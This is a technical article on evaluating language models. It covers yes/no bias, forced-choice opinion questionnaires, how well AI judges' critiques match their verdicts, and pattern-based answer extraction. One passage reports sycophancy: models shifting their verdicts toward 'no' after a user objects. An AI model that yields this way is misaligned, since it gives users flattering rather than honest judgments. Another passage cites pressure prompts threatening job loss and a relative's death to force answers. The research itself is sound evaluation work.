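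Other studies also disagree about the direction of the bias. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" in all the models it tested on yes/no datasets. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". All 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers on seven-step logic chains were "False". This might reflect a similar lean, but only testing with reversed questions could show that.

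Lack of knowledge may be one cause of the bias toward no. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer no when they lack the relevant knowledge. Offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced the bias. Chain-of-thought prompting tended to increase it, whereas the reasoning settings reduced the Claude models' biases on moral dilemmas.

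#### When a user pushes back

The bias can also change during a conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user. They had models judge short accounts of people's actions, then added a line in which the user objected, and asked again. Their measure of yes/no bias is

$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"wrong?"}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"acceptable?"}) - 1$$

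This is the same quantity as $b$, written in terms of yes rates. Without an objection, it was at most 6.6 percentage points in either direction. That is far below Claude Haiku 4.5's bias on the moral dilemmas, although that model was tested in both studies. The models were certain about most of these actions and had answered earlier in the conversation. Both facts probably reduced the bias.

When the user objected, answers shifted towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and objection and towards "yes" in nine. The largest shift was 26.4 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after the user claimed to be certain. A test that uses only one phrasing picks up half of such a shift. If the test asks only "Was the action wrong?", a model that had said "yes" and now leans towards "no" appears to have changed its moral judgment.

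Averaging the answers to the two phrasings removes a bias towards "no" only if the bias can change both answers. If the model already answers "no" to one phrasing every time, a stronger bias can change only its answers to the other, which shifts the average. Huang and Zhang therefore relied mainly on free-form replies that ended with a line stating the verdict.

### Forced choices about values and opinions

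Researchers began giving language models political questionnaires soon after ChatGPT appeared. A popular one was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had used the test and found that ten had prompted the models to pick one of the four answers.

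They then tested ten models without forcing a choice. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95% the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63% it gave arguments for both sides, and in only 6% it refused to answer.

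Forcing the models to choose turned many of these responses into political positions, but the result depended on the wording of the prompt. One prompt included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not with prompts that added such threats, and GPT-4 hardly ever complied with either kind of prompt.

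The prompt's wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. The shifts on the political map were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When Röttger and colleagues let models answer in open text, the models' positions changed again.

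These models are old, but the method is still in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to make large comparisons, but accepts that the test results describe positions on the questionnaire rather than free political reasoning.

Forced choice is easier to justify for comparing models than for describing any one of them. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios about cultural values, each with two legitimate options. Changing the framing moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures.

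That order may not carry over to what models write unprompted. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of measuring the values of open models. The values a model expressed in ratings matched those in its forced choices better than those in its spontaneous text. The position of the options affected the choices of every model with enough usable data.

### Choices that disagree with their explanations

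An evaluator may ask for a short explanation alongside the forced choice and expect the two to agree. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested whether they do, using 200 statements expressing stereotypes. Eight models had to fill in two fields, a selection and a rationale, in tasks modelled on four existing bias tests. Three AI judges then decided whether each rationale endorsed the stereotype.

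The answer and rationale fields conflicted in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In 31.2% of all responses, the model selected the stereotyped answer but did not endorse the stereotype in its rationale. The reverse happened in 3.0%.

This rate doesn't measure how often models contradict themselves. If a task asks which of two people a sentence is more likely to describe, a model can select the stereotyped person and explain that the association is an unfair stereotype. Both statements can be sincere, because the selection answers the task and the rationale comments on it. Gan and colleagues warn against treating the two as measurements of the same thing. Counting only selections would still show much more bias than counting only rationales.

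Some of the gap may come from the judges' mistakes. On a sample of difficult cases, their majority verdict on the rationale matched the final human label only 75.9% of the time, though this rose to 91.3% when all three judges agreed. Counting only unanimous verdicts still left the overall rate of disagreement close to a third.

Asking for an explanation can also change the model's answer. Selections in the two-field format matched those in each task's usual format in only 61.2% of comparable cases. If the published score is based on answers given without explanations, the evaluator should collect explanations in a separate run.

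Rewording has a smaller effect. Models changed their selection on 10.5% of statements on average when they answered three equivalent wordings of a question, compared with 6.3% when they answered the same wording three times. Changing the type of task reversed the order of nine of the 28 pairs of models at least once, so the stable rankings in *GYROval* may not hold for other tests.

### Free text with a second model to transcribe it

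Huang tested a remedy that removes the answer code. The model reads the dilemma and the two courses of action, then states in its own words what it would do. The prompt tells it not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model reads the reply and records which course the first model chose, or that it didn't clearly commit to either. The second model doesn't judge the dilemma itself.

Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a decision. In the 22,471 replies where both judges found a commitment, they never recorded opposite decisions. Swapping the order of the options given to the judges changed no decision. For each configuration, the decisions also correlated with the model's separate ratings of the same dilemmas, typically at 0.87.

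High agreement shows that the decisions were easy to read, not that a model would decide the same way if the dilemma were worded differently. The two judge families are also not fully independent, because one comes from a company whose models were tested. For the human check, the paper's author alone read 120 hard cases. The author almost always agreed with the judges on which course a model had chosen, but agreed on whether it had committed itself in only 88% of cases with one judge and 78% with the other.

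The prompt also began with "You must decide", so it was still a forced choice. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, partly because of that instruction. It told a model that would normally set out both sides, as many did in the political tests, to choose one instead.

### A protocol for binary questions

These steps apply to questions of fact as well as opinion, and to an AI judge that marks answers correct or incorrect. An evaluator can run steps 2 to 5 on a sample of questions before deciding how to ask the full set.

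1. **Decide whether the answer has to be binary.** If the question asks for a value or an opinion, let the model answer freely and keep "no clear position" as a possible result. If it asks for a fact, consider allowing "I don't know". Where a plain yes or no is necessary, let the model reason first.

2. **Ask in both directions and both orders.** This takes four prompts per question: the original and its opposite, each with "yes or no" and "no or yes". Check that the two directions really are opposites, since a model can consistently say no to both "approve?" and "oppose?". Rewriting the whole question on a few items will show whether the result depends on how the opposite is worded.

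3. **Repeat the sample with neutral labels.** Let A mean yes in half of the prompts and no in the other half, and vary the direction and order as before. If the model keeps choosing the same letter, it has a label bias. If it keeps choosing whichever letter means yes, it is drawn to the affirmative verdict.

4. **Calculate $z$ and $b$ for each question before averaging.** A pull towards yes on one question and towards no on another would cancel out in the average. Report how many questions had a $z$ near zero and a large $b$, because the model gave no readable judgment on those.

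5. **Include questions that are close for the model.** Ask each prompt several times to find them. A low bias on questions that the model always answers the same way is weak evidence that it has none.

6. **If there is an answer key, score the opposite questions as pairs.** A model that always says yes gets 70% on a test where 70% of the correct answers are yes. If it has to answer both a question and its opposite correctly to earn a mark, it gets zero.

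7. **Use free text as a check or a replacement.** If the free-text decisions differ from the yes/no answers, report both. Have two judges from different companies transcribe the decisions, and read a sample that includes the replies they marked as having no clear position.

8. **Record what each model actually did.** Report the exact prompts, the share of answers that the software could not read and the number of reasoning tokens used. If one phrasing produces many more unreadable answers than its opposite, $z$ and $b$ may be misleading, and the evaluator should recover the missing answers before calculating them.

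## Asking an AI judge for a verdict

In Huang's free-text test, the second model only had to record which course of action the first had chosen. Evaluators also use AI judges to decide how good a response is, for example whether medical advice is complete or which of two essays is better. Such questions often have no answer key, so the judge has to form its own view and then express it in the format the evaluator wants. It can therefore reach a sound assessment and still record the wrong mark.

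### When the critique and the verdict disagree

A typical judge prompt contains the question, the response and a criterion. It asks for a critique (a short written assessment) and a verdict. The verdict may be a true/false label, a score, or a choice between two responses.

Suppose the criterion is "Tells the patient to take the tablets with food and to avoid alcohol", and the judge returns this:

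{"explanation": "The response tells the patient to take the tablets with food. It does not mention alcohol.", "criteria_met": true}

According to the critique, a required element is missing, but the verdict is a pass. The scoring software reads only the verdict, so the response gets full credit for that criterion. If the criterion is worth five of the ten points and the response earned the other five, it scores 100% instead of 50%.

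The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the critique or the verdict is wrong. The response may warn about alcohol in a later paragraph that the critique overlooked, in which case the pass is correct.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited whether judges' critiques support their verdicts. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, marked two small models' answers to medical and scientific questions, in eight settings. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each response, criterion, critique and verdict and decided whether the critique supported the verdict.

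In seven of the eight settings, true/false verdicts matched their critiques more often than scores from 0 to 10 did. This is partly because a score has more ways to be wrong. A critique that finds one of two elements missing clearly supports "false", but less clearly supports a 3, a 5 or a 7. The auditor also counted a critique as a mismatch if it was too vague to justify the verdict, so not every mismatch was a contradiction.

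Verdicts also matched their critiques more often in seven of eight settings when the judge gave the verdict first. This consistency is easy to achieve, because a judge that has already written "true" can write a critique to fit. Accuracy did not suffer much, and verdict-first prompts were more accurate than critique-first and verdict-only prompts in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then be misled by it. Both judges were small, so these results are not a good reason to make a strong judge answer first.

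Asking about all the criteria in one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge's critiques and verdicts much less consistent, while the results for gpt-oss-20b were mixed.

Criteria that describe a fault are another likely source of mismatches. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, the correct verdict is "false", even though the critique is favourable. Zhang and colleagues' prompt includes several examples to explain this. An evaluator can avoid the problem by rewriting the criterion as "Is concise".

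### One judgment in two formats

A judge can also give answers that seem to disagree when only the format of the question changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether the sentences were similar.

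These answers need not conflict. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model that calls sentences similar only from 4 upwards would give both answers. Since the two sentences describe the same event, both answers may be too low. A model would be more clearly inconsistent if it rated one pair 3 and called it dissimilar, but rated another pair 2 and called it similar, because no single cut-off could explain both results.

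#### Tracing the judgment inside the model

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the source of such differences inside five open models. The five tasks were to judge grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, the sentiment of reviews, and the quality of chatbot responses.

They started with pairs of prompts that had the same form but opposite correct answers, such as one with similar sentences and one with dissimilar sentences. For each prompt, they calculated the model's expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings $r$ weighted by their probabilities:

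$$\mathrm{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

They then estimated how much the expected rating would change if each connection between two components of the model carried the signal from the other prompt, and ranked the connections by that estimate. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference between the two prompts. For comparison, Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task.

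Next they repeated the tracing with a version of each task that asked for a label, such as yes or no, instead of a rating, and compared the results. They call the components that both formats use the *latent evaluator* and those that only one format uses *task formatters*. When Gemma 3 12B judged grammar, it used three of the 17 attention heads they analysed (components that move information between parts of the text) for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels. The shared components were mostly in the middle and later layers of the models, and the formatters were typically near the end.

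To test whether the shared components were specific to judging, the researchers switched them off. In four of the models, this destroyed the ratings but generally did less damage to factual knowledge than switching off an equal number of random components. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18% with the shared components off, but only to 56% with random components off. Its shared components therefore seem to be used for more than judging.

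In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the activity of the shared components during a rating prompt, then inserted it into a label prompt that would normally get a negative answer such as "No". If those components carry the judgment, the answer should switch to the positive label. The table shows how often it switched.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot responses |
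|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transplant worked almost every time on four of the tasks. But across all the models, it switched more than 90% of answers in only six of 24 combinations, and fewer than half in 16.

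Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgment is stable but the output step is fragile. They take the successful transplants as evidence that the shared components carry the judgment, and the failures as evidence that the formatters did not use it. On that reading, neither outcome could count against their theory. They acknowledge that a failure could instead mean that the shared components represent the judgment differently in each format, so the problem would extend beyond the output step. They doubt this because adjusting a single direction in the activity of those components could still change the output where the full transplant failed.

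That makes a partly shared judgment plausible, but the evidence that the output step is fragile is strong only for Qwen2.5-7B. A stable judgment can also be wrong. The experiments measured ratings and labels that the models gave immediately, so they don't explain why a judge might contradict its own written critique.

### Scores and head-to-head choices

An evaluator can have a judge score each response separately or show it two responses and ask which is better. The two methods often give conflicting results. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared them on 10,800 pairs of responses in *TrustJudge*. They counted a conflict when the judge picked the lower-scoring response, called a tie between responses with different scores, or picked a winner between responses with the same score.

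| Judge | Conflicts with 5-point scores | Conflicts with expected scores on a finer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% |

Many of these conflicts may not be contradictions, because two responses can both deserve a 4 on a five-point scale even if one is slightly better. Position bias also contributes, because each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the judge picked a different winner the second time.

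An expected score preserves more of the judge's assessment than the most likely score does. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, expected scores on the original scale reduced conflicts to 17.1%, a 100-point scale alone reduced them to 17.9%, and using both reduced them to 14.9%.

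*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 650 questions and six answers to each. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its head-to-head choices 77.7% of the time. When all six came from the same model and were closer in quality, agreement fell to 41.5%. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement of the 13 judges in both tests.

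Ties probably explain why the rate is only 41.5%, when random scores without ties would agree with the choice between two answers half the time. Answers of similar quality often get the same score, and Feng and colleagues count a result as consistent only if the higher-scoring answer also wins the comparison. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that the judge usually reversed its preference.

#### Preferences that go in circles

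Head-to-head choices can also conflict. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no way to rank them. Wang and colleagues also count it as a violation when a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. This second pattern can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B had a violation in 15.2% of groups of five responses and GPT-4o in 24.3%. Most violations involved ties. Wang and colleagues reduced the rates to 4.4% and 6.0% by adding the judge's probabilities from both orders instead of calling a tie whenever the winners differed. Suppose a judge gives A 70%, B 20% and a tie 10% in one order, and A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10% in the other. A totals 110, B 70 and a tie 20, so A wins.

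### Judging without a written rationale

Dropping the critique would remove one source of disagreement and make judging cheaper. But when Feng and colleagues told judges to give only their decision, most became less consistent on answers that differed clearly in quality. On answers of similar quality, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few strong ones, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved.

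Zhang and colleagues found that verdict-only prompts gave the most repeatable results. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt several times, and a judge that writes no critique produces less text that can vary between runs. Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and checked whether the preferences formed a sensible ranking. A judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but would do badly when the order changes.

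Fixed criteria helped more reliably than a free-form rationale. When a judge wrote its marking criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, it changed its preference 16.1% less often after the two answers swapped places. Feng and colleagues think judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next.

For answers of similar quality, human preferences also changed with the order of the answers in 33% of pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model in the study. But different people judged the two orders, so the human figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

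### Judges that return only probabilities

*Typed decision models* take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had eight of them judge which of two responses was better. A typical language-model judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much.

The format mattered even without a written answer. The researchers moved the same text from a single block into separate fields for the question and the responses. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.8% for a model called Jev to 10.4% for Solar Decide, with a median of 4.5%.

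Some of Solar Decide's changes were due to chance, because on one of the two question sets it changed 9.5% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt. Clef Flash shows the effect of moving the text more clearly, because it repeated every verdict when the prompt stayed the same but changed 9.4% when the text moved. Repeating a prompt is therefore not enough to show that a judge is robust.

All eight models were also sensitive to the order of the responses, which hardly affected the five language-model judges from 2026. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered the typical accuracy of the typed models from 99% to 42% and that of the 2026 language models from 97% to 30%, even though the language models wrote a short explanation before their verdict. The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the original responses were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity,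 and the emotional rewrite may have made the better response less clear.

The probabilities can help an evaluator find doubtful verdicts. Irrelevant changes reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%, excluding the tests with an emotional tone or a citation on the better response. The same threshold won't suit every model, though. On questions from real preference data, Solar Decide's average confidence was 90%, but it was right only 67% of the time.

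### Setting up a judge

A true/false verdict suits a criterion that a response either meets or doesn't, while a graded scale suits qualities that vary by degree. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, scores from 0 to 10 separated many responses that received the same true/false verdict. The prompt should describe what each level means, or at least the ends and the middle of the scale. If the evaluation also needs a pass or fail, evaluators should choose a cut-off before the run and have the software apply it to the score, because asking the judge a second question could bring in the biases of yes/no answers.

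If the provider supplies token probabilities, evaluators can use them to calculate the expected score. Otherwise, they can approximate it by having the judge score each response several times and averaging the results. For head-to-head comparisons, they can show the judge each pair in both orders and combine the results.

An AI judge should be able to declare a tie, because one that has to pick a winner between two equally good responses may decide based on their order or tone. With expected scores, exact ties are rare, so the evaluator can set a small margin within which two responses count as equal. Wang and colleagues recommend a small margin over none. Evaluators should also check how the software handles an even split. Three of the typed models returned the first option whenever the probabilities were 50/50, which hides the tie and favours whichever option comes first.

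There is less evidence for abstention, since the judges in these studies could at most declare a tie. It still makes sense when the judge lacks the information or expertise to decide, because a tie would wrongly suggest that the responses are equally good. The prompt has to define when to abstain, because judges may use different thresholds, as Huang's did. Evaluators should report abstentions separately and have a person or another judge review them.

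If the judge writes critiques, evaluators should check a sample of them against the verdicts. A second model can do this using the rules Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor. A pass is consistent only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion, and a fail is consistent if the critique identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. The second model should not mark the response again. Evaluators should first test it on some verdicts they have deliberately reversed, because the AI judge in Santano's study missed about a quarter of the reversals. When it finds a mismatch, they should reread the response before changing the mark, since the critique may be wrong rather than the verdict.

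Judging each criterion separately can prevent some mismatches. In the tablet example, the judge could give separate verdicts on food and alcohol, and ordinary software could pass the response only if both are positive. The judge could still get either verdict wrong, but it could no longer note that the alcohol warning is missing and then pass the whole response.

Evaluators should keep the wording, layout and scale the same for every model in a comparison. Before the full run, they should also mark a sample in a second format. If the ranking of the models changes, they should report both results or have people mark the responses on which the formats disagree. A panel of different judges can also help. In two tests by Feng and colleagues, panels of three were 2% to 15% more consistent than their best member, whereas debates between copies of the same model usually reduced consistency.

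## Extracting the answer from the response

When a test has an answer key, evaluators don't need a judge to assess each response, but they still need software to find the answer in it. The software can search the text for a pattern, prompt the tested model again for a short answer, or pass the response to a second model trained to pick out answers. Each method can return an answer that the tested model did not give.

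### Pattern matching

A regular expression is a pattern that describes the text to look for, such as "answer is" followed by a capital letter. Searching for a match takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same text. But the evaluator has to guess how models will phrase their answers and decide which match to use if there are several.

Take the appliance problem again, with the options A) 20%, B) 28%, C) 36%, D) 40% and E) 42%. The correct answer is B. Here is an invented response:

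> A quick guess is that the answer is D, because 60 − 20 = 40. But the discount applies to the retail price. If the cost is 100, the retail price is 160 and the sale price is 128, so the answer is B. I also checked C, but 36% is too high.

A human reader would have no trouble seeing that the model settled on B. Five plausible rules return five different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| First capital letter from A to E that stands alone | A |
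| First letter after "answer is" | D |
| Last letter after "answer is" | B |
| Last capital letter from A to E that stands alone | C |
| Letter after "Answer:" | nothing |

The first rule matches the article "A" as if it were an option. Using the last match works here because the model corrected itself, but it would fail if the response ended with "A common mistake is to think that the answer is D."

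Many tools try several patterns in turn, so their order matters too. Molfese and colleagues wrote 18 patterns and used the first one in their list that matched anywhere in the response. "Correct answer is" followed by a letter comes before a plain "is" followed by a letter. The list therefore correctly extracts B from "My first guess is D. On reflection, the correct answer is B." but wrongly extracts D from "The correct answer is D. On reflection, it is B."

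#### The last stray letter

MMLU-Pro, whose options run from A to J, has a fallback for responses that don't follow the requested format, and Nowak and colleagues list its three patterns. The first matches "answer is" followed by a letter, and the second matches "Answer:" followed by a letter. If neither matches, the third takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J anywhere in the response. If there is none, the software picks an option at random.

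The third pattern can recover the answer from a response that ends "so it must be B". But if the invented response had said "it must be" instead of "the answer is" both times, this pattern would return C, the option the model had just rejected. The letter may not refer to an option. It could come from "vitamin C" or "hepatitis B", or be the pronoun "I", which is also the label of the ninth option, so a response that ends "I cannot determine this" would be scored as choosing option I. If a response hits the length limit, the pattern returns whichever letter the model mentioned last.

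The random choice adds a few undeserved marks, about two points if 20% of responses are unreadable and each question has ten options. It also hides how many responses were unreadable, because every response ends up with a letter.

How often a fallback is needed depends on the model. Nowak and colleagues adapted these patterns to extract the full text of an option. For ten of their 13 models, the first pattern was enough for more than 95% of the MMLU-Pro responses. For one DeepSeek model, it was enough for only 73%, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. The last fallback, which takes the final sentence, was used for 17% of that model's responses.

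### A second prompt to the same model

Kojima and colleagues' second prompt, which shows the model its own reasoning and asks for the answer, avoids much of this guesswork. The reply is usually a few words long, so a simple pattern can extract the answer. Some newer methods also have the model generate the option letter in a separate step after its reasoning.

The drawback is that the model writes a new answer instead of quoting the original. In their check, Rao and colleagues asked what the last step had computed. An evaluator who extracted answers with that question would have recorded Claude Sonnet 4's 31 contradicting answers as correct. To recover the declared answer, the prompt should ask which final answer the response states, and the evaluator should check some replies against the original text.

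### A separate extraction model

*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained models solely to extract answers from responses. Each model receives the question, the response and the permitted answers, and returns one of those answers or the label "[No valid answer]".

The team fine-tuned 19 open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 26,900 responses with labelled answers. GPT-4 labelled each response twice, using different prompts. People then relabelled all the maths responses and any others whose two labels differed.

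The table shows results on responses to tasks not used in training. OpenCompass and LM Eval Harness are widely used evaluation tools that extract answers by matching patterns.

| Method | Correct extractions | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| LM Eval Harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

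The marks are correct more often than the extractions because a wrong answer usually scores zero even if the software extracts a different wrong answer or none. Someone who checks only the marks will therefore underestimate how often extraction fails.

The comparison somewhat favours xFinder, because its training data followed the same labelling rules as the test and the test prompts did not ask for a fixed closing phrase, which makes pattern matching harder. Still, a model's score can depend heavily on the choice of patterns. Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% on GSM8K with the patterns from LM Eval Harness, 77.0% with those from OpenCompass, 2.2% with those from a third tool, UltraEval, and 80.2% with xFinder. Yu and colleagues used the same prompts for every tool, so UltraEval's patterns might do better with the prompts they were written for.

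### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues tested both approaches on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks: the corrected version of MMLU and the science question sets OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. To compare the approaches with human readers, they took 1,000 responses from the MMLU set, 250 for each of four prompts. Four readers, who did not see the answer key, recorded each response's answer or marked the response as having no valid answer.

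The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100. Like Scott's $\pi$, kappa adjusts for chance.

| Prompt | Patterns | xFinder, 8 billion | xFinder, 0.5 billion | Between readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 84.3 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| Answer in a required format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Solved examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

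If the four letters were about equally common, a kappa of 84.3 means the patterns and the readers disagreed on roughly 31 of 250 responses, and a kappa of 97.9 means they disagreed on about four.

Some of these disagreements were not misreadings. The readers found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 responses with reasoning. Eleven of those gave conflicting answers, ten ran out of tokens, seven were irrelevant and one was a refusal. The readers had instructions to reject responses with conflicting answers, so an extractor that returned the declared letter from one would count as wrong.

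#### Easy extraction or free reasoning

Molfese and colleagues conclude that evaluators face a trade-off. A required format makes the answer easy to extract but can prevent useful reasoning, while free reasoning tends to improve the answers but makes them harder to find. Averaging their published scores for the eight models on the MMLU set shows how the extraction method affects that comparison:

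| Extraction | Answer in a required format | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| xFinder | 57.9% | 60.3% |

Reasoning seems to make no difference when patterns extract the answers, but it adds more than two points when xFinder does. For Llama 2 7B, reasoning appears to lower the score from 43.1% to 37.7% with patterns, but raises it slightly with xFinder, from 43.3% to 43.7%.

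The 512-token limit probably exaggerates the trade-off, because it cut off ten of the 250 responses with reasoning but none of those in the required format. Some of those ten might have ended with a clear answer. The reasoning prompt also set a format for the answer, "exactly as 'Answer: [label]'", but the small models in the study followed that instruction less reliably after writing a derivation.

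Evaluators can often avoid the trade-off by letting the model reason freely and asking for a last line in a fixed format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two alternatives across 36 open models. On GSM8K, the models averaged 43.1% when they could write only the answer line, 73.6% when they could reason first, and 73.6% with no format instructions. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 38.0%, 44.3% and 42.6%, in the same order. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, requiring the fixed line lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 76.5%. There the line had to quote the exact words of the passage, which is harder than giving a letter or a number.

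### How often patterns find nothing

Even when the prompt asks for a fixed last line, many models leave it out. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told their models to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer, then counted how often pattern matching failed to extract an answer. The table shows these failure rates for some of the models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
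| Llama 3 1B | 26.0% | 36.4% | 28.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | 47.4% | 32.4% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.1% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0% | 7.4% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 17.4% | 51.1% | 1.3% | 15.8% |

Larger models usually complied more often, but Llama 3 70B complied less often on MATH than the 1B version. Some failures, especially on hard questions, may be responses that hit the 2,048-token limit.

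A failed extraction lowers the score only if the missing answer was correct. To measure the loss, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the pattern-based marks with those of a large AI judge, which agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 responses. Llama 3 3B lost 14.0 points on MMLU-Pro to answers the patterns could not extract, far less than its failure rate of 47.4%. Llama 3 70B lost 71.5 points on MATH, so it had solved most of the problems but must have stated the results in a form the patterns did not match.

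A low failure rate can also be misleading. The pattern found an answer in nearly 96% of Qwen3 32B's responses to MMLU-Pro, but the model still lost 37.7 points, only 1.3 of them because of unreadable answers. The pattern captured everything after "Final answer:" on the line, and the captured text had to match the key exactly. "Final answer: B) 28%" would not match, and extra text of this kind probably explains most of the loss. Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, pattern-based marking lowered Qwen3 32B by an average of about 18 places among the 36 models and raised Gemma 3 4B by about six.

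Evaluators sometimes use pattern matching first and turn to a model only when the patterns find nothing. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with a small model they had trained to mark responses against the answer key. On multiple-choice questions, patterns alone marked 88.8% of responses correctly, the combination marked 90.5% correctly, and the small model alone marked 97.7% correctly. The combination helped little because most of the errors were in responses where the patterns had found something.

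### Decimal marks and other numerals

Extracting numbers can also go wrong because number formats vary by language. English speakers write two thousand as 2,000, but French and German speakers can write it as 2.000, which an English reader would take for 2 with three decimal places.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that this affected scores on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. They began with a number parser from Kaggle, a website that hosts benchmarks. It works in four steps:

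1. Keep only the text after the last answer label, such as "Answer" in English.
2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last number, treating a dot as a decimal point.
4. If the number contains a dot, delete any zeros at the end, and then the dot if nothing follows it.

For the English "2,000", step 2 correctly produces 2000. For the French "2.000", step 4 removes the three zeros and the dot, leaving 2. A French price of "18,00" becomes 1800 because step 2 deletes the decimal comma. If a model separates thousands with a space, as in "2 000", step 3 returns 000.

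Peter and colleagues replaced the parser with one that takes the last number in the response, treats two zeros after a comma or dot as cents, and drops them. They also corrected mistranslated and ambiguous questions. The table shows how each change affected the French scores.

| Model | Old parser | New parser | New parser and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
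| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
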